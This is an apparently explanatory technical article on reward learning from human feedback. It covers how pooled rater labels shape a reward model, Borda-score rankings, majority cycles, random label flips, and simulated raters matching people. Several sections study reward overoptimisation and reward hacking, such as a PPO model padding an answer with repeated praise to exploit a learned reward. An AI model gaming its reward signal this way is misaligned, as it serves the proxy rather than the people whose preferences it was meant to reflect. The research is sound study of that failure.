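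Even infinite data of this kind wouldn't distinguish a divided pool from inconsistent raters. The theorem recovers a distribution of weights, and the researchers assume that each set of weights belongs to a person. If every rater gave length a weight of 2 on half their days and −2 on the rest, their three-way choices would also split 44%, 12% and 44%. A second choice from the same person could reveal the change only if they made it on another day.

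## What does a model trained on pooled labels optimise for?

Standard training ignores who gave each label, so a pool of raters produces the same reward model as one inconsistent rater with the same choice probabilities. What that model represents depends on where the probabilities come from. DeepMind's simulator calculates them from one set of scores, while in a group of people they come from many individual preferences, some of which may conflict.

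### Labels from a single set of scores

With enough labels on the crayon query, training sets the learned gap at about 1.07, the simulator's own gap. The labels depend only on this gap, so the scores themselves stay unknown, but this makes no difference when a model chooses among responses to the same prompt.

The random draws make learning slower. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.07 with 1,000 labels and about 0.007 with 100,000. But the noise doesn't add a second set of preferences, so a learner with enough labels, enough capacity and comparisons that connect all the responses ends up ranking them as the simulator does. The small networks that Dwaracherla and colleagues trained could only approximate this result.

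The DeepMind team first fitted the simulator to labels from many of Anthropic's crowdworkers, training Gemini Pro to give each response the single score that best fitted all those labels. The learner therefore optimises for the average preferences of a real pool of people, with fresh noise in each label it learns from.

The average also covers two sets of instructions, since some of Anthropic's raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on the same data. They call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", which includes the rater's identity and instructions. They tested whether each reward model preferred a safe response or a harmful one that a user had obtained by tricking a chatbot:

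| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels optimises for a compromise that matches neither instruction. DeepMind's simulator used both datasets too, so its scores probably reflect a similar compromise. This may have mattered little in the 2024 experiment, because the prompts all came from the helpfulness data, where the two instructions should conflict less often.

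### Majority cycles

A simulator with one score per response can't pick A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time each. If it usually picks A over B, A has the higher score. If it also usually picks B over C, A must score higher than C. A few random labels can form a cycle by chance, but the cycle disappears as more labels are collected.

A pool's preferences can form a lasting cycle even if each person is perfectly consistent. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the pool prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This happens if one-third of the pool rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A Bradley–Terry model gives the three responses equal scores, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

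In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that no single set of scores can match every majority preference if those preferences form a cycle, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For three responses, they estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a pool of raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters draw their rankings from a standard random model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

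The last result applies less to large pools, because in that random model the choice probabilities of an unlimited pool follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and so form no cycle. The cycles appear because a small panel represents the pool imperfectly. Neither the 6% nor the theorem measures how often real raters' preferences over language-model responses form cycles.

### How a reward model ranks responses when raters differ

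Most disagreements don't form a cycle, but the reward model still has to settle them. Suppose 55% of a pool rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. A Bradley–Terry model trained on this pool nevertheless gives B the highest score:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
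| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A response's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, while B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so B has the higher score. Everyone ranks B first or second, but 45% of the pool rank A last.

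Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward always ranks responses by Borda score, under these conditions:

- There are unlimited labels, so the recorded shares equal the pool's choice probabilities.
- Every pair of responses is equally likely to appear.
- The reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- The best-fitting scores are finite. A small penalty on large scores guarantees this even when one response always wins.

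The proof depends on what happens when training stops improving the fit. Raising B's score raises its predicted chance against every rival at once. If the predicted chances add up to less than B's actual shares, a higher score fits better, and if they add up to more, a lower score does. At the best fit the totals are equal:

sum over rivals c of σ(r_B − r_c) = sum over rivals c of p(B, c),

where σ is the logistic function and p(B, c) is the share of the pool that prefers B to c. In the example, the model predicts that B beats A with probability 0.63 and C with probability 0.82. These add up to 1.45, which is also the sum of the true shares, 0.45 and 1.00. If we also count a tie between each response and itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every response. A response with a higher total share must therefore have a higher reward. (A penalty on large scores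 changes the equation slightly but not the ranking.)

The individual predictions can still be wrong. The model predicts that 63% prefer B to A when only 45% do, because one set of scores can't fit all three comparisons.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the theorem's central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They also relax the condition that all pairs be equally likely. If developers draw both responses independently from any distribution, the reward follows a weighted Borda score, in which comparisons against common responses count more.

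This makes the winner depend on what the language model tends to write. If A and B are equally common in the example, A wins unless C makes up more than a tenth of the responses, in which case B does. If the language model phrases C in many slightly different ways, B gets more easy wins and can come out ahead, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must first decide how to measure closeness.

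The method for choosing queries could also change which response wins. Passive exploration uses responses as the model writes them, so it would favour B if C were common. An active method that soon stopped asking about C would mostly compare A with B and tend to learn that A is better. With DeepMind's simulator, both methods would approach the same ranking if the learner were flexible enough. An experiment with such a simulator can show which method learns faster, but it can't show that the two methods might learn to prefer different responses with human raters.

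Developers can also change the result before training by replacing the individual labels for a pair with the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues note that many do. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which puts A first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF respects majority preferences under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their result assumes that a single evaluator labels each comparison. The data then contain no split votes, but one person's label may not match the majority of the pool.

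Borda scoring also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.45 and A would win with 0.55. This would require many raters to coordinate and to know which other responses the developers were comparing.

Real reward models don't fully meet the third condition, because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses. Ge and colleagues, whose theorem Halpern and colleagues explain, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the weights that best fit the rest of the data may put that pair in the wrong order. The Borda result therefore describes ideal training, and a real reward model may depart from it.

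### Strong and weak preferences

Borda scores reflect how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose one rater scores the first response 4 points above the second, and another scores it 1 point below. They choose the first response with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, so the pooled choice probability is 0.63. A reward model trained on their labels therefore learns a gap of 0.51, whereas the average of their gaps is 1.5, which would give a choice probability of 0.82.

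The difference arises because a strong preference and a very strong one produce almost the same labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) summarises a result by Shirali and colleagues, who showed that the difference depends on how widely preferences vary.

It can also reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example, where most raters preferred the crayons by 10 points but a minority preferred physics by 40.

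Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but could leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

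Ignoring preference strength also has the advantage that raters with extreme preferences gain no extra influence, because a Borda score averages the response's position in each rater's own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

The loss is large in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about raters whose satisfaction with each response lies between 0 and 1, where η measures how reliably they choose the response they like more. For large η, average satisfaction with the best response can be about η times that with the Borda winner, or more. No method that uses one anonymous label per rater can guarantee keeping this factor much below η/2. Both results are for the least favourable pool, so they don't show how much satisfaction a typical pool would lose.

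### From a reward to one favoured answer

A reward model still gives A a score, even though B's is higher. The next step, optimisation, can remove A from the output almost entirely. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by exp(s × reward) and rescales the total to 1. The strength s increases as developers weaken the penalty. If the model starts by writing A, B and C equally often, the fitted rewards from the example lead to these shares:

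| Strength s | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | less than 1% |
| 10 | less than 1% | more than 99% | less than 1% |

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. If a model wrote B only 5% of the time, a sample of 100 responses would include B 99.4% of the time, and the reward model would select it. In this pool, 55% of people would then almost never see their first choice.

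The model still optimises for the pool, in the sense that B has the highest average chance of being preferred. DeepMind's win rate measures nearly the same thing, because it is a Borda score with Gemini Nano's responses as the alternatives. A high win rate doesn't show that the model serves every member of the pool well, because the average can rise while some members' results get worse.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this averaging may help explain why some models seem to give "the safe average" answer. Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. But safety training could also make answers bland, and the theory alone can't show how much each contributes.

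Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily serve more people. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that its responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other model, without first giving each response a score. In the three-way cycle, it would produce A, B and C equally often. But Liu and colleagues prove that when one response beats every other by majority vote, the trained model produces only that response if there is no penalty for departing from the starting model. In the 55–45 pool, it would then always produce A, which 45% of people like least.

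### Experiments on averaging

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used simulated raters to measure the harm from pooling preference labels. They created three groups of 20 raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. The team trained one reward model on all the labels, then sorted the raters into three clusters by the responses they had preferred and trained a separate model for each cluster.

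| | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |

The figures are the share of raters' choices that a model predicted correctly. The group whose choices the pooled model predicted best gained the least from separate models and ended up with the least accurate predictions. The pooled model did no better than chance, which is plausible when three groups have incompatible preferences, because a single reward can't favour both short and long answers to the same prompt.

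The 21-point improvement is large, but the comparison of groups is less certain. The team tested on a quarter of the raters, or roughly 240 comparisons, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points. The reported fall in the gap between groups, from 15.9 to 9.6 points, could be due to chance. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to a majority dominating two minorities, yet they created three groups of equal size. They also designed the raters to conflict, so the experiment shows how much averaging can reduce accuracy when tastes are opposed, but not how often real people's tastes conflict.

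In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from the premise that a question can have several valid answers. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 people in Malaysia which responses they would accept to prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. There were 107 prompts, each with three responses. Three people judged each prompt, and each person could accept any number of the responses.

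On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three participants accepted two or more of the same responses. Picking only the most accepted response would discard others that also had majority support. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgments, which a forced choice between two responses would have hidden.

The 79% doesn't by itself show that people agreed about which responses were valid. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and the examples Chua and colleagues quote are coherent. One person accepted an answer about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle with career obligations.

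The study also didn't train a reward model. A reward model would score every response, and the alternatives would disappear mainly during optimisation. If most people accept several answers, always giving one of them may do less harm than the forced choices suggest, because many who prefer another answer would still accept it.

### The case for pooling

Pooling labels works well when raters share a goal and differ mainly in their mistakes. Xue and colleagues scripted 100 annotators who all judged by the same true reward. They therefore treated disagreements between annotators as errors to remove, and aimed to match the performance of a learner with a perfect teacher. Training a separate reward model for each annotator would have preserved those errors.

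Raters' tastes can also differ without changing the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward ranks responses by their average value to raters if individual raters' differences from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition would fail in the Pell Grant example, where a few people value one answer far more than the rest do. But it may be a reasonable approximation when two explanations differ only slightly in style. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

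Pooling also makes better use of scarce labels. Suppose two equally large groups choose a response with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65. A pooled estimate of 0.60 is off by 0.05 for each group, but it uses twice as many labels as a separate estimate would. With fewer than about 95 labels in total, the pooled estimate is on average closer to each group's true probability. With more labels, separate estimates are closer. Since most queries receive only a few labels, splitting the data by group can make estimates less accurate, unless a model can learn a group's tastes across many queries.

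Developers who use one reward model also don't need to know who is asking. Gopinadh and colleagues form their clusters from the responses each rater has already preferred, and a new user has no such history. If a system can't tell users apart, giving everyone the same answer can satisfy more people than giving different answers at random. Suppose 74.5% of users always prefer the crayons and the rest always prefer physics. Giving everyone the crayons matches 74.5% of them. Choosing randomly in the pool's proportions matches only 62%, although it sometimes gives physics enthusiasts the answer they want.

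### Is it "akin to optimising for a pool"?

The DeepMind phrase accurately describes the source of the simulator's scores, which are a compromise among the labels of many crowdworkers. A learner that ranks responses by those scores is approximately optimising for the crowdworkers as a group.

The phrase is misleading about the role of randomness. The pool's influence comes from the labels that trained the simulator, and it would be the same whether the simulator's repeat agreement were 0.62 or 1. Dwaracherla and colleagues infer the pool from the fact that the simulator often gives different labels for the same query. But if the simulator always chose the response with the higher score, its repeat agreement would be 1, and a learner with enough data would still rank the same response highest for each prompt.

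The simulator combined the raters' preferences before the experiment began, so the learner never encounters two raters who want different things. To study how a method handles such conflicts, researchers need to simulate raters with separate scores and report both the trained model's average win rate and how well it serves each rater.

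## Does it matter whether label noise comes from many raters or from random flips?

With enough data, random noise in a simulator's labels doesn't change which response a learner ranks highest. But real experiments have a limited number of labels, so noise makes the reward model worse and can cause overoptimisation sooner, though some experiments have produced overoptimisation without any label noise. Most researchers who study this imitate noise by flipping a fixed share of labels at random. In the main experiment that compared random flips with differences among simulated raters, the flips did more damage.

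### AlpacaFarm's noisy pool

When Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in 2023, they wanted its labels to vary about as much as people's do. They made 13 simulated raters from OpenAI models, five with GPT-4, four with ChatGPT and four with the older Davinci003. The raters' prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many queries they contained. One GPT-4 rater was also told to prefer long responses, and another to prefer short ones. All 13 ran at a sampling temperature of 1, so even a single rater could give different answers to the same query.

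The team then reversed each training label with a probability of 25%. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, because half of the tosses match the original label anyway. They evaluated finished models using the pool without flips.

They measured variability as held-out error, the chance that one label differs from the majority of three others. They also checked whether win rates eventually fell as models scored higher on the learned reward:

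| Source of labels | Held-out error | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | not reported | Apparently |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 | No |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

The single GPT-4 prompt ran at temperature zero, so its remaining inconsistency probably came from changes in the order of the two responses or in the other queries in the prompt.

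Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, but kept rising with the single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have greatly overestimated how long developers can safely optimise. The prompt also made best-of-n selection with 1,024 responses look much better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but people preferred the PPO model.

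The GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, as often as the pool did and almost as often as another person did (66%). So a simulator can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still give misleading results about overoptimisation.

### Flips or raters?

The noisy pool differs from the single prompt in having 13 raters and random label flips. Dubois and colleagues tested these separately, using best-of-n selection, and the flips caused most of the overoptimisation. Without flips, win rates kept rising for both the single prompt and the pool. With flips, overoptimisation appeared even when all the labels came from one prompt, and it was strongest with flips and the pool together.

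This doesn't show that differences among real raters are harmless. Raters built on the same OpenAI model tended to agree, so the pool may have behaved more like three raters than 13. Language models may also disagree less than people do in general. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of samples, and it cites earlier work in which people disagreed more.

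The choice of 25% also weakens the comparison with people. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation, so the noisy pool's resemblance to the human results is partly a result of that choice.

The held-out errors suggest that 25% is too high. If the team tested these rates on the pool, 17.5% flips would have raised its held-out error from 0.26 to between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on how much the queries differ in difficulty. That is above the 0.35 for human labels, yet the reward model trained at that rate didn't overoptimise. Human labels led to overoptimisation with less noise, so something other than the amount of noise probably contributed.

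Dubois and colleagues describe the flips as within-rater noise and the differences among the 13 raters as inter-rater variation. Single labels can't confirm this, because a flipped label could also represent a rater who sincerely disagrees with most of the pool. A 25% flip rate is also high for accidental errors. A rater with firm preferences who randomly reversed a quarter of their answers would repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), whereas people repeated theirs at least 68% of the time in the repeat tests described earlier.

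### How flips weaken a reward model

If a share f of labels is flipped, a choice probability of p becomes

q = f + (1 − 2f)p.

Randomly flipping 25% of labels lowers a choice probability of 0.9 to 0.7 and repeat agreement from 0.82 to 0.58. The preferred response stays the same, but its lead is halved, from 0.8 to 0.4.

A response's Borda score is an average of choice probabilities, so it changes by the same formula. Flipping therefore pulls all Borda scores towards one half without changing their order. With unlimited labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model would rank the responses as it would have without the flips. Win rates keep their order for the same reason, so Dubois and colleagues could leave the flips out of their evaluation.

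The harm comes from having limited data. To estimate the original p as precisely as before, researchers need more labels by a factor of

q(1 − q) / [(1 − 2f)² p(1 − p)].

When 25% of labels are flipped at random, it takes 4 labels to provide as much information as one unflipped label if raters are evenly divided on the query, and 9.3 if 90% of them prefer the same response. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 training labels therefore contained at most as much information as 2,500 unflipped ones.

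A loss of this kind should make a reward model gradually worse, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports such a decline as random noise increases. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Im and Li that moderate noise needn't prevent effective learning if the data is well structured.

A less accurate reward model doesn't have to cause overoptimisation, however. Gao and colleagues consider a learned score that equals the true score plus an independent error, with both normally distributed. If a response's learned score is x above average, its true score is on average

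x × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the learned score is real. Selecting harder still improves the true score, only more slowly than the learned score suggests.

The true score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen mainly when optimisation reaches responses unlike those in the training data. Suppose raters don't mind one or two exclamation marks but dislike twenty, and the training responses never contain more than two. A few flipped labels could teach the reward model that exclamation marks are slightly good. This does little harm when the model chooses among ten ordinary responses, but among thousands it may choose one with twenty exclamation marks.

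Random flips can therefore produce a consistent error in the learned reward, even though the flips have no pattern. But a reward model trained on clean labels could also learn to give higher scores to responses with exclamation marks, if it is too small to capture what raters want or if better responses in the training data happened to contain more of them.

### Overoptimisation without noise

Gao and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that over-optimisation can occur without random flips. Their six-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the responses, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised for the learned rewards with both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell.

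For best-of-n selection, the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The constant α describes how quickly the score improves at first, and β how quickly errors in the reward erode the improvement. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). The team chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

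Larger reward models overoptimised less, and so did those trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. Training on the same labels four times made no difference to the gold score, while collecting four times as many labels improved it substantially. Too few labels can therefore produce a poor reward model even when every label agrees with the gold model.

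For one experiment in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and scored them with a reward model trained on preference labels. They then defined a true score that equaled the reward model's score except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the reward model's score rose. Best-of-n selection first improved the true score and then lowered it. The decline came entirely from this consistent error at the top of the scale, because the two scores were equal everywhere else.

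### Adding flips to the gold model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, published in 2024, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models and added label noise. Its gold model was a seven-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human labels. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, either unchanged or with 25% flipped, and repeated some tests with 35% flipped.

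The researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time. But if two labels for the same query are each flipped with probability 0.25, they differ 37.5% of the time. Flipping about 15% would have made them differ 25% of the time. At the 25% flip rate, repeat agreement is 0.625, almost the same as the 0.62 of DeepMind's simulator, but random flips make every query equally noisy, while DeepMind's simulator is less consistent on close calls.

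The study's appendix also gives a practical reason for the flips. Without them, overoptimisation was hard to see in best-of-n experiments, even with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Some of the reward models trained on clean labels still overoptimised, but their error on held-out labels didn't predict which ones.

The formula of Gao and colleagues helps explain why the effect was hard to see. If the gold score peaks at n = 1,000, it loses only about 4% of its gain by n = 12,500. If it peaks at n = 16, it falls below its starting level by then. Noise that moves the peak earlier can therefore make obvious a decline that would otherwise lie mostly outside the tested range. The same may be true of AlpacaFarm, where the team usually stopped at 1,024 responses. The clean pool and the single GPT-4 prompt showed no overoptimisation within that range, but they might have with more responses.

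Khalaf and colleagues later reran the design with between 10,000 and 80,000 labels, flipping either none or 25% of them. Overoptimisation sometimes appeared without flips, but it was more pronounced with them and easier to see when there were fewer labels. Noise and a shortage of labels therefore had similar effects, as one would expect from the calculation of lost information.

The largest recent experiment, reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used more realistic noise. A gold model with 70 billion parameters scored the responses, and the experiment compared labels that always favor the higher-scoring response with labels drawn at random by the Bradley–Terry rule. Random drawing reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, mostly on pairs with similar scores.

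They proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. By this rule, cutting the useful data to a quarter would also cut the best n to roughly a quarter.

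The proof covers both kinds of label, though noise can reduce the gain for a given number of comparisons. In the experiments, the peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely with clean labels and slightly less closely with random ones. For the smallest reward model (0.6 billion parameters), the curve explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with random ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

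These results are compatible with AlpacaFarm's. Overoptimisation can occur whenever a reward model makes consistent errors on responses that optimisation can reach. Noise makes such errors more likely and can make the decline start earlier, but model size, the amount of data and the choice of training responses also matter. Overoptimisation can therefore occur in a simulator without noise, and seeing it doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator has the right amount of noise.

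### Do the same methods win?

Researchers who compare learning methods mainly need a simulator to put the methods in the right order. Dubois and colleagues tested this by running each method twice, once with simulated labels and simulated evaluation, and once with people in both roles. These are the win rates against Davinci003 for the models they trained both ways, along with two models trained only on example answers:

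| Model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Expert iteration trains the language model on its own best-of-n responses, and binary FeedME trains it on the preferred response from each labelled pair.

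The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94. When the team included models they hadn't trained, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, the correlation rose to 0.98. The higher figure is less informative about learning methods, because almost any sensible judge would put GPT-4 near the top and an untuned model near the bottom.

The 0.94 reflects a single swap, between the two models that used no preference labels. The four methods that did use them ranked in the same order in both columns. This is encouraging, but four methods would match by chance one time in 24. All of them also started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and used fairly simple, single-turn instructions.

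The simulator was less reliable for choosing settings. The best penalty for moving away from the starting model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, so a developer who copied the simulated setting would have used a penalty ten times too weak. The team notes that the best value depends on when training stops and on the scale of the learned reward.

Noise affects that scale because it shrinks the gaps between learned scores. But if all queries are equally hard, the held-out errors imply that typical gaps would be only about 1.6 times larger with human labels than with the noisy pool. The amount of noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain the tenfold difference.

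The team also asked whether models trained on simulated labels would please people directly. They trained separate PPO models on three kinds of label and had people compare the results with Davinci003:

| Training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on labels from the noisy simulated pool, which reproduced overoptimisation, gave a model no better than the starting model, while labels from the more consistent GPT-4 prompt gave a clear improvement. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent judge for training a model intended for release.

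The ensemble study provides another test of whether noise changes the order of methods. Its researchers trained five reward models on the same labels with different random starting points, and combined their scores in three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average score, and worst-case optimisation uses the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty from the average when the five models disagree. With best-of-n selection, the chosen responses had these win rates against those chosen by a single reward model, according to the gold model:

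| Method | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Worst-case | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 57.2% | 58.2% |

All three methods beat a single reward model with or without flips, and the win rates of worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation differ too little to matter. But the gold score showed that mean optimisation overoptimised with flips while the two more cautious methods did not, a difference that is not visible in the win rates. A study with only clean labels could have missed this weakness.

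With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also gives an example of what went wrong with a single reward model. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO model named the correct one and then repeated many times that it was a major hub.

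*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a lower noise rate by flipping 15% of the labels. This reduced every algorithm's gold score, but the paper's method, BSPO, still did better than the alternatives. In a separate human evaluation, ordinary PPO had improved after 79 training steps but was much worse after 158, while BSPO kept improving. The decline under human judgment therefore also occurs with raters other than AlpacaFarm's.

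### When noise depends on the query

Flipping a fixed share of labels remains a standard way to imitate human noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Noise, subjectivity and contradiction are different problems, and random flips imitate only some of them well.

Standard training ignores who gave each label, so the source of the variation doesn't matter when it affects every query equally. A pool in which a quarter of raters always prefer the shorter response is then equivalent to a unanimous pool with 25% of its labels flipped at random.

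Labels from many raters and randomly flipped labels give different results when the raters' disagreement is concentrated on certain queries. Suppose a quarter of all labels favour the response that is worse by the researchers' standard. If these labels are spread evenly, 75% of the labels on every query still favour the better response. If they all fall on one-third of the queries, 75% of the labels on those queries favour the worse response. More data would then make the reward model more likely to rank the worse response higher on those queries. Random flipping at 25% would not have this effect.

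Some newer simulations vary the noise from query to query. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. It compares uniform flips with flips that mostly affect close calls, and describes the second kind as more realistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flipping probability for each query, using features such as response length, because long responses are harder to judge.

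Noise also differs between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated noise rates of up to nearly 50% for public preference datasets. At exactly 50%, random flips would remove all information about which response raters preferred. But a dataset that averages near 50% noise could still be informative if some of its queries were much less noisy than others.

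Some rater biases can be simulated with random flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for preference labels, unequal error rates in the two directions are equivalent to a single symmetric rate under certain conditions. For example, suppose raters make a mistake 30% of the time when the better response comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, they make a mistake 20% of the time overall, the same rate as with 20% random flips. However, shuffling the order doesn't remove a bias towards long responses, because changing a response's position doesn't change its length.

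Groups of raters with opposing tastes are harder to imitate with random flips. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with several human judgments per item and found that raters often split into clusters or opposing camps rather than varying slightly around an average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging over such conflicts creates false patterns in the reward, which a language model can exploit. If so, differences among raters would themselves be a cause of overoptimisation.

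The paper has no experiment supporting that argument, and AlpacaFarm's pool without flips is some evidence against it. But that pool was a weak test because only two of its 13 raters had explicitly opposed instructions. A stronger test would compare a pool of raters with lasting, conflicting tastes to a single rater whose labels are flipped often enough to give the same average repeat agreement.

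Inconsistent raters can also push labels in one direction. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated similar prompts inconsistently tended to rate them as less harmful. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters from small samples, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random flips would weaken "harmful" and "harmless" labels equally, so a simulator that relied on them would not reproduce this shift towards leniency.

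## How closely do simulated raters match people?

Random flips can't reproduce tastes or mistakes that follow a pattern, so some researchers have language models play particular people instead, based on their age, opinions or earlier choices. The simulation can then match people at four levels:

- It ranks models in the same order as people do.
- Its answers divide among the options in the same proportions as people's.
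- Each simulated person makes the same choices as the real person they represent.
- Each simulated person is as consistent over time as a real one.

A simulator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Take the earlier mixture, in which 80.6% of raters usually choose the crayons and everyone gives their usual answer nine times in ten. The crayons get 74.5% of the labels, and self-agreement is 82%. Here are five ways to simulate that pool:

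| Simulated raters | Labels favouring the crayons | Match with the real person's label | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the crayons every time | 100% | 74.5% | 100% |
| All choose the crayons with probability 0.745 | 74.5% | 62% | 62% |
| Realistic tastes, assigned to people at random | 74.5% | 62% | 82% |
| Each person's usual answer, every time | 80.6% | 90% | 100% |
| Each person's usual answer, nine times in ten | 74.5% | 82% | 82% |

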